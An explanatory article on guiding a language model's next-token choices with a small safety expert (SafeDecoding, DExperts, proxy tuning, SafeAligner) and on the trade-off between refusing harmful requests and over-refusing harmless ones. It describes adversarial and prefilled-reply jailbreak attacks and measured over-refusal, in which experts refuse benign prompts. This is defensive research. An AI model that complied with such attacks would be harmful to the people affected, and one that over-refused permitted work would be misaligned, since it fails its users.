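# Guiding a language model with a safety expert during generation: the trade-off between usefulness and safety

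## What is being balanced when a safety expert guides a model's output?

A large language model, here called the base model, writes a reply in small pieces. Before each piece, it computes a probability for everything that could come next, and a program then picks one option. Developers can influence that choice with the probabilities from a second model, the safety expert, which they have trained to refuse harmful requests. The base model's learned parameters (its weights) stay unchanged. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a version of this technique that several later methods build on.

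If the safety expert has too little influence, harmful replies get through, but if it has too much, the system refuses harmless questions or makes arithmetic mistakes. Most of the research concerns how much influence to give the expert, and whether a better design can avoid some of these refusals and mistakes.

### How a model picks its next word

The pieces are tokens: whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks. For each token in its vocabulary the model outputs a raw score, the logit. Logits can be any number, so a function known as softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the usual form:

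p(t) = exp(z_t / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Here z_t is the logit of token t, the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. The result is the next-token distribution. If there were only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The first token's probability would rise to about 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and fall to about 51% at 2.

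A decoding rule is then used to choose the next token from the model's probability distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Ancestral sampling, the simplest form of random sampling, draws a token in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* that greedy decoding can get stuck in repetition, while ancestral sampling picks very unlikely tokens too often and the text loses coherence. Two common compromises are top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. Under any of these rules, the program appends the chosen token to the text and the model computes a new distribution for the next position.

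Temperature, top-k and top-p all adjust the next-token distribution before a token is sampled, and Welleck and colleagues put adjustment by a second language model in the same class. Guidance by a safety expert therefore requires no changes inside the base model. It does require access to the next-token distributions, which commercial interfaces increasingly do not provide, so in practice only companies that host their own models and people who run open-weight models can use it.

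An early token can set the direction of a whole reply because each token becomes part of the input for the next. Xu and colleagues found that when Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model, was given an adversarial prompt, "Sure" was by far the most probable first token. But "I", "Sorry" and "As", which typically open a refusal, were still among the top candidates. An expert that raises the probability of those tokens can change the outcome without further training of the base model.

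### What each model contributes

The base model, trained on a vast body of text, contributes broad abilities, including writing, explaining, coding and solving problems. It has usually had safety training too. Many of the experiments use chat models that already refuse plainly harmful requests and fail mainly on adversarial ones.

The expert makes refusal more reliable, and it can be trained on little data or be much smaller than the model it guides. Xu and colleagues had the base model answer 36 harmful queries from 18 categories, used GPT-4 to select the effective refusals, and fine-tuned a copy of the base model on them. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, used a 1.1-billion-parameter expert to guide a 13-billion-parameter model. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, generally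 used the smallest available model from each base model's family, so that one expert could guide several larger models.

Ideally, the safety expert and the base model agree on harmless requests, so guidance changes little, and diverge on harmful ones, where the expert's refusal should prevail. This is only partly true when the expert is small. An expert a twelfth the size of the base model will also diverge from it on a hard mathematics problem, because the smaller model is worse at mathematics.

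Every method of this kind specifies how to combine the base model's and the safety expert's next-token probabilities, when to do so, and how strongly. The program first selects a set of candidate tokens to choose from at a given step. Xu and colleagues include tokens that rank high in both models, while Shen and colleagues include tokens that rank high in either. The program then moves each candidate's probability from the base model's value towards the expert's.

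The gate is the rule for when the expert guides the output. In SafeDecoding, the expert guides only the first two tokens. Shen and colleagues use the expert only once the accumulated disagreement between the models passes a threshold. The guidance weight, α, sets how strongly the expert guides the output. At zero, the base model's probabilities are unchanged, and larger values move the output further towards the expert. The gate and the weight interact, since a large weight does little damage if the gate seldom opens.

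### Helpful, harmless, and two opposite errors

The usual terms, "helpful" and "harmless", come from Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. A helpful system clearly attempts to do the task or answer the question, so long as that isn't harmful. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory output and politely refuses to assist with dangerous acts. Askell and colleagues added that what counts as harmful varies with culture and context, including who is asking and where.

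Helpfulness and harmlessness are in tension, and Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained preference models, which score responses as human raters would, on data for either helpfulness or harmlessness. Each model did much worse than chance when judging the other quality. Models trained on both kinds of data could judge both, and larger models did so better.

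*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) finds that the tension persists in more recent work. It compares 54 reward models, some trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data and others, the specialists, on only one of the two. The mixed model reproduced about 62% of the correct judgements made by at least one specialist on safety tasks, and 57% on helpfulness tasks. All 54 came from two families of small models, so the interference may well shrink with size, as the 2022 results suggest. Still, the finding gives some reason to keep a safety specialist separate instead of training everything into one set of weights.

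Two requests from the test suite *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) show what can go wrong. In one, a user asks how to kill a person, and in the other, a user asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A good system refuses the first and answers the second. Answering the first is called harmful compliance, and refusing the second is called over-refusal. A system could avoid all harmful compliance by refusing every request, though it would then be useless, or avoid all over-refusal by answering every request.

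Over-refusal can occur even when a request contains no misleading word. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as refusing when a safe and plausible answer is possible, and gives the example of the owner of a small shop who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The request really is about theft, but its purpose makes it harmless.

*XSTest* has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe counterparts. With its developers' original system prompt (standing instructions), Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model fully or partly refused only four of the 250, but it also complied with more unsafe requests than any other model tested. When Röttger and colleagues gave it a protective system prompt, it gave fewer unsafe answers but fully or partly refused almost 19% of the safe prompts. This result shows a trade-off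 for only one safety measure on one model.

Utility is the broader term for how well a system serves harmless requests. It covers both whether the system answers and how good its answers are, so a muddled explanation or a wrong sum reduces utility even if the system refuses nothing. Developers take such losses seriously. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company Anthropic wants its models to behave, that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'".

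### Why intervene during generation?

The obvious alternative to guidance is more safety training for the base model itself. This is expensive and requires large sets of carefully prepared human preference data. Shen and colleagues point out that developers typically have to repeat it for each model or new checkpoint (saved version). With guidance, developers train the expert instead, and how much this saves depends on the design. If the expert is a fine-tuned copy of the base model, each model still needs its own training run, though a light one, whereas a whole family of models can share one small expert that is compatible with all of them.

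Retraining can also weaken the model's existing abilities. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines this "safety tax" as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. In *Safety Tax* (2025), models that had already been trained to reason became safer after safety training but less accurate on three reasoning benchmarks. The training data that restored safety more effectively also reduced accuracy more.

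This does not always happen. In 2022 experiments by Bai and colleagues, training for both helpfulness and harmlessness hurt small models but improved the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters on general language tests that gave no worked examples. The risk is still real, especially for reasoning models.

Guidance leaves the model's original abilities in place, and an operator can restore the original model at once by switching guidance off. While it is on, though, guidance can make answers to harmless requests less useful, because the expert can influence the choice of tokens there too. When Xu and colleagues guided Vicuna-7B, its answers to harmless instructions scored slightly lower for helpfulness and depth but slightly higher for clarity and factual accuracy.

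### Measuring the balance

Studies of this trade-off repeatedly use four measures. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial harmful requests that draw a harmful response. The harmful score is a judge model's rating of a response from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm), averaged over a test set. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. Task accuracy is the share of problems the system solves correctly, often on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where one wrong token halfway through can make the answer wrong. All four depend on how researchers classify responses. Xu and colleagues, for example, counted an attack as successful whenever the reply lacked a stock refusal phrase.

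No single measure is enough. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both errors in 21 open-weight models. These are five of their results on the *OR-Bench* prompts:

| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
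| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The table also illustrates a trade-off curve. Llama-3-8B does worse than Qwen-2.5-7B on both errors, so nobody who cares only about these two errors has a reason to prefer it, and the same goes for Airavata. Moving between any two of DeepSeek, Qwen and Falcon lowers one error and raises the other. Options that no alternative beats on every count form the Pareto frontier, and a line through them is the trade-off curve. The choice among points on the frontier depends on how much each error matters.

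Across all 21 models, the two error rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032). Cui and colleagues had earlier found a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety and over-refusal in 32 models. The two studies used different samples and also measured safety differently. Cui and colleagues scored safety as the share of toxic prompts that a model rejected, so a model that refused readily scored higher on both measures. Al Hasan and Biswas counted only harmful content, so a model could answer a toxic prompt harmlessly without penalty. Their result makes it plausible that a system can have low rates of both errors, as Qwen-2.5-7B does in their study.

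Neither correlation shows what happens when an operator turns up the guidance weight, α, on one system. To find out, researchers hold the two models fixed, vary α and plot safety against utility. Wang and colleagues did this with their small expert and SafeDecoding's method of combining the models. They tested safety with prefilled replies, which already begin with compliant words, so the model has to recover. High weights badly damaged GSM8K performance, and low ones left the system unsafe. Shen and colleagues likewise found no fixed α that gave both high safety and high utility. A better method would have to move the whole curve outwards, giving more utility at each level of safety.

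Whether one method outperforms another overall depends on the measures used. Shen and colleagues compared their method with SafeDecoding on Llama 3.1 8B. Theirs had a lower attack success rate with ten prefilled tokens (3.3% against 52.4%) and higher GSM8K accuracy (78.8% against 68.7%). But it handled more prompts wrongly on *XSTest*, which mixes safe and unsafe prompts (21.8% against 14.9%), so neither method is better on all three measures.

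## How are the two models' predictions combined, and what does the guidance weight trade away?

Most methods that guide a base model with a safety expert start from one of two formulas. The linear rule mixes the two models' probabilities, and the geometric rule mixes their logarithms. α is the guidance weight in both.

### Mixing probabilities

SafeDecoding and several later methods use the linear rule. For each token t, the new probability is

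p(t) = p_base(t) + α (p_expert(t) − p_base(t))

This is the same as (1 − α) p_base(t) + α p_expert(t). When α is 1, the expert's distribution replaces the base model's. For values between 0 and 1, each token's probability lies between the two models' values, and the probabilities still add up to one. If the program samples at random, this is equivalent to drawing each token from the expert with probability α and from the base model otherwise.

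An invented example shows why α is hard to choose. The expert is a small model that is good at refusing and bad at arithmetic. The first prompt is a harmful request, and the models predict the first word of the reply. "Sure" and "Here" begin a harmful answer, while "I" and "Sorry" begin a refusal. The second prompt is a sum whose next digit should be 7.

| Prompt | Token | Base model | Expert | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 |
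|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Sure | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.425 | 0.275 |
| Harmful | Here | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.065 |
| Harmful | I | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.205 | 0.263 |
| Harmful | Sorry | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.295 | 0.397 |
| Arithmetic | 7 (correct) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.450 | 0.350 |
| Arithmetic | 8 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.425 | 0.515 |
| Arithmetic | other | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.135 |

Greedy decoding picks "Sorry" over "Sure" once 0.04 + 0.51α exceeds 0.80 − 0.75α, at an α of about 0.60. It picks the wrong digit over the right one once 0.20 + 0.45α exceeds 0.70 − 0.50α, at about 0.53. No fixed α produces the right token on both prompts, and any value between 0.53 and 0.60 produces the wrong token on both.

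With random sampling, the system's behavior changes steadily with α instead of switching at these thresholds. Each increase of 0.1 in α raises the combined probability of the two refusal words by 8 percentage points and lowers the probability of the correct digit by 5. At an α of 0.5, the system would refuse half the time and give the correct digit 45% of the time.

The expert's guidance also has many more chances to cause an error in a long calculation than in a single digit. If guidance cuts the chance of a correct token from 99% to 98.5%, the chance of getting 100 such tokens right in a row falls from about 37% to 22%.

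### Mixing logarithms

The geometric rule adds log-probabilities:

log p(t) = (1 − α) log p_base(t) + α log p_expert(t) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Put another way, the program raises the base model's probability to the power 1 − α and the expert's to the power α, multiplies them and rescales. Many papers write the rule with logits instead. A model's logits differ from its log-probabilities by an amount that is the same for every token, and rescaling removes that amount, so the two versions agree. (Some methods instead multiply the base model's probabilities by an exponential function of a safety score.)

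Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023) proved in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* that the geometric mixture has the smallest possible weighted sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences from the models it combines. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. The geometric rule is therefore the best compromise between the models by this measure, but the proof doesn't show that the resulting text will be safer or more useful, because the divergence doesn't distinguish a wrong digit from a harmless change of wording.

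The two rules differ most for tokens that only one model rates as likely. Suppose the expert gives a refusal word a probability of 0.5 and the base model gives it 0.001. At an α of 0.5, the linear rule produces about 0.25, and the geometric rule produces about 0.02 before rescaling. Under the geometric rule, a very low probability from either model keeps the combined probability low, so the base model can nearly block a refusal. Under the linear rule, the expert alone can make a refusal likely, but it can just as easily make a mistake likely.

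In the two-prompt example, the geometric rule lowers both thresholds. Refusal is now the top choice when α is above about 0.56, and the wrong digit is the top choice when α is above about 0.52. The gap is narrower, but still no α gives the right output on both prompts.

### Weights above 1

When α is greater than 1, the formula extrapolates past the expert, away from the base model. This can be useful if the expert is only slightly safer than the base model, because it exaggerates whatever safety training changed. Wang and colleagues used a weight of 2 for Vicuna in one mode of their method because Vicuna resisted attacks less well than Llama 2.

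The linear rule can then produce negative values, which are not valid probabilities. With α at 1.5, "Sure" gets 0.80 − 1.125 = −0.325 and "Sorry" gets 0.805, though the four values still add up to one. The program has to convert the values into valid probabilities before it can sample, and one common way is to apply softmax.

Softmax keeps the tokens in the same order, so it doesn't affect greedy decoding. It greatly affects random sampling, because softmax is designed for logits, which can lie far apart, and its inputs here mostly lie between 0 and 1. In the last column of the table above, softmax changes "Sorry" from 0.397 to 0.288 and "Here" from 0.065 to 0.206. Over a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, softmax would give most of the probability to nonsense. Random sampling therefore requires a short list of candidates or another way to turn the values into probabilities, such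 as setting negative values to zero and rescaling.

The geometric rule never produces negative values, but extrapolation can inflate the probability of very unlikely tokens. If a token has a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the base model and 1 in 1,000 under the expert, then with α at 2 the program squares the expert's value and divides by the base model's. The result is 0.1 before rescaling, even though the token is very unlikely under both models.

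### Which tokens may compete

For these reasons, most methods choose a set of candidate tokens before they apply the formula. Under the intersection rule from SafeDecoding, the program takes the k most probable tokens of each model, raises k until the two lists share at least c tokens, and keeps only the shared tokens as candidates. Under the union rule, the candidates are the top c tokens from each model. Wang and colleagues set c to 10.

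The choice of set can matter as much as α. Suppose c is 2 for the harmful prompt above. The base model's three most probable words are "Sure", "Here" and "I". The expert's are "Sorry", "I" and, if a tie is broken that way, "Sure". The lists share two words, "Sure" and "I", so the search stops there and excludes "Sorry", the expert's most probable word. The refusal must then begin with "I", which overtakes "Sure" only when α exceeds about 0.71. With a union set, all four words are candidates, and the threshold is 0.60 again.

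Intersection is meant to keep text fluent, because both models must rank a token high for it to be considered. With a small expert, it can also remove good tokens. For example, if the expert ranks the correct next step of a calculation low, that token may be excluded even when the base model ranks it high. As a safeguard, Wang and colleagues use the base model's own list when none of its top few tokens appear in the intersection. For text that looks harmful, they switch to the union, so that refusal words can be chosen even if the base model ranks them low.

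Once a refusal is competitive with other continuations, extra weight may add little. Wang and colleagues tested their switching method on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with 330 harmful requests and replies prefilled with 20 tokens. When they raised the union weight from 0.6 to 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 6.4% to 5.2%, a difference of four requests. This is expected with greedy decoding, which picks the highest-scoring token regardless of its lead. Raising the intersection weight to 0.6 slightly weakened the defence, with an attack success rate of 8.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger weight makes the guided output agree more with the expert, which their method treats as a sign that the request is harmless. Their ablation gives 4.5% for the default weights, but their main results give 5.8% for the same method and 4.5% for a different defence, so the lower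 figure may be a copying error.

### Subtracting an anti-expert

The linear and geometric rules move the base model towards everything the expert does, including its mistakes. An anti-expert offers a way to isolate the part that concerns safety. *DExperts*, by Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), established the formula that later work adopted:

z(t) = z_base(t) + α (z_expert(t) − z_anti(t))

Here z stands for the logits. For probabilities, this amounts to multiplying the base model's probability for each token by (p_expert / p_anti)^α. A token gains only if the expert assigns it a higher probability than the anti-expert does, so tendencies the two share cancel out. If the base model is also the anti-expert, the formula becomes the geometric rule.

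DExperts dealt with toxic language and predates most work on refusals. Liu, Sap and colleagues fine-tuned an expert on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and an anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. They used both to guide GPT-2 Large, an early language model. Before applying the guidance, they kept only the base model's most probable tokens, so that the guidance would not inflate the probability of unlikely ones.

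They then generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. With α at 2, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 52% to 13%. Perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose from 25.5 to 32.4, so the text was somewhat less fluent. Sampling from the non-toxic expert alone lowered the toxicity figure only to 46%, so most of the reduction came from the contrast between expert and anti-expert.

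Human raters saw a smaller benefit. They judged the guided text less toxic than GPT-2's 10% more often than they judged it more toxic. Part of the gap arises because the automatic test uses the most toxic of 25 continuations, while the raters compared individual ones.

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, by Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), applied the same formula more broadly, to make a large untuned model behave like a chat model without training it. The expert was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the anti-expert was the untuned model of the same size, and α was 1. The difference between the two small models' predictions stands in for the change that tuning would have made to the large model's predictions.

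Proxy tuning cut the share of toxic replies from the untuned 70-billion-parameter model from 67% to zero on a test of hateful statements. Averaged over five measures, it closed 88% of the gap between that model and its directly tuned version. The small pair of models transferred arithmetic ability less fully than safe behavior. GSM8K accuracy rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, compared with 51.8% for direct tuning, so proxy tuning closed only about half of that gap. At 13 billion parameters, it closed about three quarters.

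*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) also supports the general benefit, reporting that a proxy-tuned Llama 3.1 consistently beat both the untuned base model and the small tuned expert. But in their code experiments, Liu, Han and colleagues found that a guided 13-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 7-billion-parameter expert alone, so a larger base model doesn't always add something the expert lacks.

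Dekoninck and colleagues addressed a different weakness, which is that ordinary subtraction changes the probability of every token even when only a few are toxic. For each token, their union operator takes the larger of the probabilities given by the base model and the toxic model. The program then multiplies the logarithm of that value by a weight and subtracts it from the base model's log probability. This penalises only the tokens that the toxic model rates as more likely than the base model does, and leaves the rest unchanged apart from rescaling. The union operator is different from a union candidate set, which only determines which tokens can be chosen.

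In a test on replies to 2,000 toxic messages from the forum 4chan, using the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia, ordinary subtraction lowered the average toxicity score from 0.264 to 0.183 but raised perplexity from 22.9 to 32.4. The union operator lowered toxicity to 0.170 and left perplexity at 22.9. At the strongest setting tested, perplexity rose to 26.2 and toxicity stayed about the same. So a more selective formula can improve both sides of the trade-off, at least until the weight becomes extreme.

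Two methods from 2024 applied anti-experts to harmful requests. One, *SafeInfer* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024), first adds a "safety vector", computed from examples of safe answers, to the base model's internal activations. It then uses the union operator to subtract the preferences of another model that was fine-tuned on harmful questions and harmful answers.

The second step, the subtraction, accounted for most of the reduction in harmful responses. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, the Llama 2 chat model gave harmful responses to 49% without any defence. The vector alone reduced this to 24%, the subtraction alone to 5.5%, and the two together to 3.6%. On a set of questions about technology, however, the vector alone raised the rate from 43% to 46%. The comparison between steps is more informative than the absolute figures, because Wang and colleagues measured a rate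 of 0% for the undefended 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on HEx-PHI. The two groups must have prompted the model or judged its answers very differently.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SafeAligner*, trained both an expert and an anti-expert, which they call the sentinel and the intruder. They used 628 harmful questions. The sentinel learned from safe answers that GPT-4 had written, and the intruder learned from harmful answers to the same questions. Their formula works with probabilities:

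score(t) = (1 − α) p_base(t) + α (p_sentinel(t) − p_intruder(t))

Suppose the two-prompt example keeps the sentinel as the expert but now also subtracts the predictions of an intruder of the same size. On the harmful prompt, the intruder gives "Sure" 0.85, "Here" 0.10, "I" 0.03 and "Sorry" 0.02. On the arithmetic prompt, it makes nearly the same mistake as the sentinel, with 0.22 for "7", 0.63 for "8" and 0.15 for the rest. Refusal is then the most likely response to the harmful prompt once α exceeds about 0.36, and the correct digit remains the most likely answer to the arithmetic prompt until α reaches about 0.93. Any α between those values gets both prompts right.

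This works only if the two small models make the same errors. If safety training makes the sentinel worse at arithmetic than the intruder, those errors no longer cancel. Huang and colleagues found that the sentinel's general ability fell sharply from the original model's, in some cases by nearly half, because it had learned to refuse. Their method still raised the average safety score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model under five kinds of attack from 1.83 to 4.24 out of 5. The average rating of its ordinary answers fell from 4.49 to 4.27 on one test and hardly changed on another. None of the four benchmarks they used is designed to detect over-refusal, which is the most likely side effect of using a model trained only on refusals.

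Both methods also require the developer to build and store a model that answers harmful questions, which is a hazard in itself.

### What happens as the weight rises

A weight has no meaning apart from its formula. An α of 0.5 in SafeAligner halves the base model's contribution, whereas DExperts always keeps the whole of it and can add the difference more than once. These are the formulas and some of the weights that researchers used:

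| Method | What the program computes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rule, Shen and colleagues | p_base + α (p_expert − p_base) | 0.1 or 0.9 |
| DExperts, for toxicity | z_base + α (z_expert − z_anti) | 2.0 |
| Proxy tuning | z_base + α (z_tuned − z_untuned) | 1.0 |
| Union operator, for toxicity | log p_base − α log max(p_base, p_toxic) | 0.96 or 0.99 |
| SafeAligner, in tests of model size | (1 − α) p_base + α (p_sentinel − p_intruder) | 0.6 |

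Each system still changes in a broadly similar way as its own weight rises. In the proxy-tuning experiments, Liu, Han and colleagues varied α from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions. Truthfulness kept improving as α rose, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4 and then fell, perhaps because stronger guidance made the model more likely to decline to answer. This looks like an early form of over-refusal, even though nobody had trained the expert specifically on refusals for that experiment.

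Huang and colleagues varied α from 0.3 to 0.8, using sentinel and intruder models of 0.5 billion parameters to guide Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion. As α increased, safety rose and general quality fell at every model size. The smaller base models became safer at low weights but also lost quality faster, while the 4- and 7-billion-parameter models kept relatively high quality at higher weights. They recommend values between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise, with higher values for risky applications.

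The trade-off was worse when Wang and colleagues used the linear rule with a small expert, TinyLlama, to guide the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. No weight gave both a good GSM8K score and safety against replies prefilled with 20 tokens. They attribute this to the difference in capability between the models, as in the arithmetic prompt above. Even their final method, which uses a weight of 0.3 while it treats a request as harmless, lowered the GSM8K score from 32.3 to 26.5.

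Shen and colleagues also used the linear rule with a small expert, but over a union set. To isolate the effect of α, they turned off the step that normally sets it for each prompt. They measured safety by harmfulness and attack success, and utility by GSM8K and FalseReject, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful. At high weights, attack success dropped quickly and utility fell almost in a straight line. At low weights, lowering α further added little utility and reduced safety more and more. They concluded that the useful middle range was very narrow, and chose to switch α between 0.1 and 0.9.

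The mathematics scores in both of these sweeps may understate the damage because they use ROUGE, which measures how many words a reply shares with a reference solution. A solution with one wrong digit can share nearly all of them. Shen and colleagues reported both ROUGE and accuracy in their main comparison. When SafeDecoding was applied to the model Qwen3, the ROUGE score fell from 90.7 to 88.2, while accuracy fell from 93.2% to 82.3%.

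Huang and colleagues found a wide middle range of workable guidance weights, while Shen and colleagues found a narrow one, but these results need not contradict each other. SafeAligner subtracts an intruder model's predictions, which can cancel some of the mistakes the small models share, and the linear rule cannot do this. The different tests may also explain the gap, since a judge that rates the quality of ordinary answers will probably detect less damage than a test made of arithmetic problems or of harmless requests that look harmful. Running both formulas on the same models and tests would separate these explanations.

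### A theory of the trade-off, and how far it applies

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, offer a reason to hope that weak guidance may improve safety with little loss of usefulness. Their theory concerns a different kind of intervention, which changes the output probabilities indirectly by adding vectors to the model's internal activations. They define alignment, B, as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it ranges from −1 to 1. Helpfulness, H, is the probability of the correct answer to an ordinary question. The strength, r, is the length of the added vectors.

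Their first theorem gives a lower bound on alignment:

B(r) ≥ tanh(Δλr + arctanh B₀)

B₀ is the alignment without steering, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight in the middle. The theorem assumes that the total change in the model's last layer separates aligned from misaligned answers by a margin of at least Δ. The factor λ converts the length of the added vectors into the size of that change. Under these conditions, alignment grows roughly in proportion to r, but if the model starts out almost entirely misaligned, the growth begins at a larger r.

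The second theorem gives an upper bound on helpfulness:

H(r) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · a(1 − ε)(1 + cr²))

P₀ is the probability of the correct answer without steering, and a and c are positive constants for a given model and question. The assumption here is that, on questions unrelated to safety, steering acts as random noise on the most probable tokens, which together hold all but a small share ε of the total probability. When steering is weak, the random increases and decreases largely cancel, so the loss starts out proportional to r². If a small amount of steering brings a gain of 0.1 and a loss of 0.01 in suitable units, doubling it brings a gain of 0.2 and a loss of 0.04, so the added steering gains less relative to what it loses.

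The theory's upper bound on helpfulness stays flat near zero, but actual helpfulness could still fall below it. Wolf and colleagues argue that helpfulness is close to the bound when the model was already likely to answer correctly. The bound also holds only with probability 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of leading tokens, which is 80% when T is 10. In their experiments, they steered models towards and away from harmful and racist behaviour, and alignment rose and performance on knowledge questions and coding fell much as the theorems predict.

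Real systems can also depart from the theory at high strengths. In the thesis *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*, Banerjee (2025) reports that attack success and over-refusal were both lowest when the strength of a safety vector was about 0.5. There was no trade-off between the two up to that strength, and both got worse beyond it. The first theorem does not predict this rise in attack success when its conditions hold, so a strong vector probably no longer separates safe from unsafe answers cleanly.

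The alignment result carries over well to combining two models' predictions with the geometric rule, which also adds a quantity proportional to the weight to every logit. Suppose the expert raises the log-probability of every refusal word by at least m more than that of every compliant word. The odds of refusal then grow by a factor of at least e^(mα), which gives a bound of the same tanh form, with mα/2 in place of Δλr. The relation is simpler under the linear rule, where B is exactly −0.8 + 1.6α for the harmful prompt above.

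The helpfulness result transfers less well because a small expert's mistakes are systematic. In the arithmetic prompt, the expert consistently prefers 8, and no opposing errors offset that preference. Raising α from 0 to 0.1 lowers the correct digit's probability by about 5 percentage points under either rule. Under the linear rule, the loss for a single sampled token cannot start out quadratic, because the correct token's probability changes linearly with α from the base model's value to the expert's. The quadratic pattern is more plausible under the geometric rule when the expert is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the base model, or when an anti-expert cancels most of the systematic error.

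Greedy decoding can also create a range of low weights where little utility is lost. A small weight changes nothing until another token overtakes the base model's top choice, so digits that the base model predicts confidently stay the same at low weights. That would explain why Shen and colleagues saw utility level off there, but so would a quadratic loss. Random sampling could distinguish the two explanations because it removes the thresholds. If they are the cause, then with a small expert and the linear rule, utility should start to fall at the first increase in α.

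## Is it enough to guide only the first few words?

If no single weight suits every token, a developer can instead apply a large weight briefly, as SafeDecoding does. Its default weight is 3, higher than any in the table above, but the expert influences only the first two tokens of each reply, and the base model writes the rest alone.

### How SafeDecoding works

Because refusal words usually remain among the top candidates even under attack, guidance only has to change their order.

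The expert needs very little training. Xu and colleagues sampled two replies from the base model to each of their 36 harmful queries and used GPT-4 to keep only the refusals, which left at most 72 examples. They then fine-tuned the expert with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. This took less than a minute per model.

A public training set would have been larger, but it would have shifted the expert's probabilities for opening tokens far from the base model's. The program considers only tokens that both models rank high, so if the two models open their replies in different styles, the few tokens they share may be ungrammatical or meaningless. Training the expert on refusals generated by the base model reduces this risk.

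At each of the first two positions, the program does the following:

1. It runs both models on the prompt and any reply so far.
2. It lengthens both lists of top tokens until they share at least five (c = 5).
3. It scores each shared token as p_base + 3 (p_expert − p_base).
4. It rescales the scores and picks a token. Under greedy decoding, this is the one with the highest score.

The score in step 3 equals 3p_expert − 2p_base, so a higher base-model probability lowers a token's score. For the harmful prompt in the earlier example, "Sorry" scores 1.57 and "Sure" scores −1.45, as intended.

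The same arithmetic can go wrong on a harmless prompt. Suppose the base model gives "The" a probability of 0.90 and "I" 0.02, while the expert gives them 0.50 and 0.20. Both models rank "The" first, but it scores −0.30 and "I" scores 0.56. The reply then starts with "I" and may become a refusal.

Xu and colleagues varied the settings on Vicuna. Attack success fell as they raised the weight, the number of guided tokens or c, then levelled off at a weight of about 3, two guided tokens and a c of about 7. The defence was slightly weaker with random sampling than with greedy decoding, because random sampling could still pick a harmful token after guidance had lowered its probability.

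### Why guidance stops after two tokens

Guiding every token could make the system too cautious with harmless requests, and it would require running both models for the whole reply. The expert's own MT-Bench score suggests how much less useful the replies could become. MT-Bench rates answers from 1 to 10 across eight kinds of task, including writing, mathematics and coding. Vicuna scored 6.70, but the expert made from it scored only 3.46 because it tended to refuse harmless prompts as well. Guiding every token with a weight of 3 would push the output even further from Vicuna's than the expert's is.

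With only two guided tokens, the system scored 6.63. The average time per token rose by 7% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2.

Xu and colleagues thought guiding the first two tokens would be enough because earlier research on attacks had shown that a model usually completes a harmful reply once it has begun to comply. They reasoned that opening with a refusal should have the opposite effect.

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty et al., 2026) gives a mathematical reason why short interventions preserve utility. If a system intervenes only in the first m steps, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its replies and the original model's is at most the sum of the divergences at those m steps. Later steps add no divergence because the original model generates them without intervention.

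The total can still be large when only a few steps are guided. Two tokens are enough to turn an answer into a refusal, and if guidance makes a token certain when the base model gave it a probability of 0.1%, that token alone contributes ln(1000), or about 6.9.

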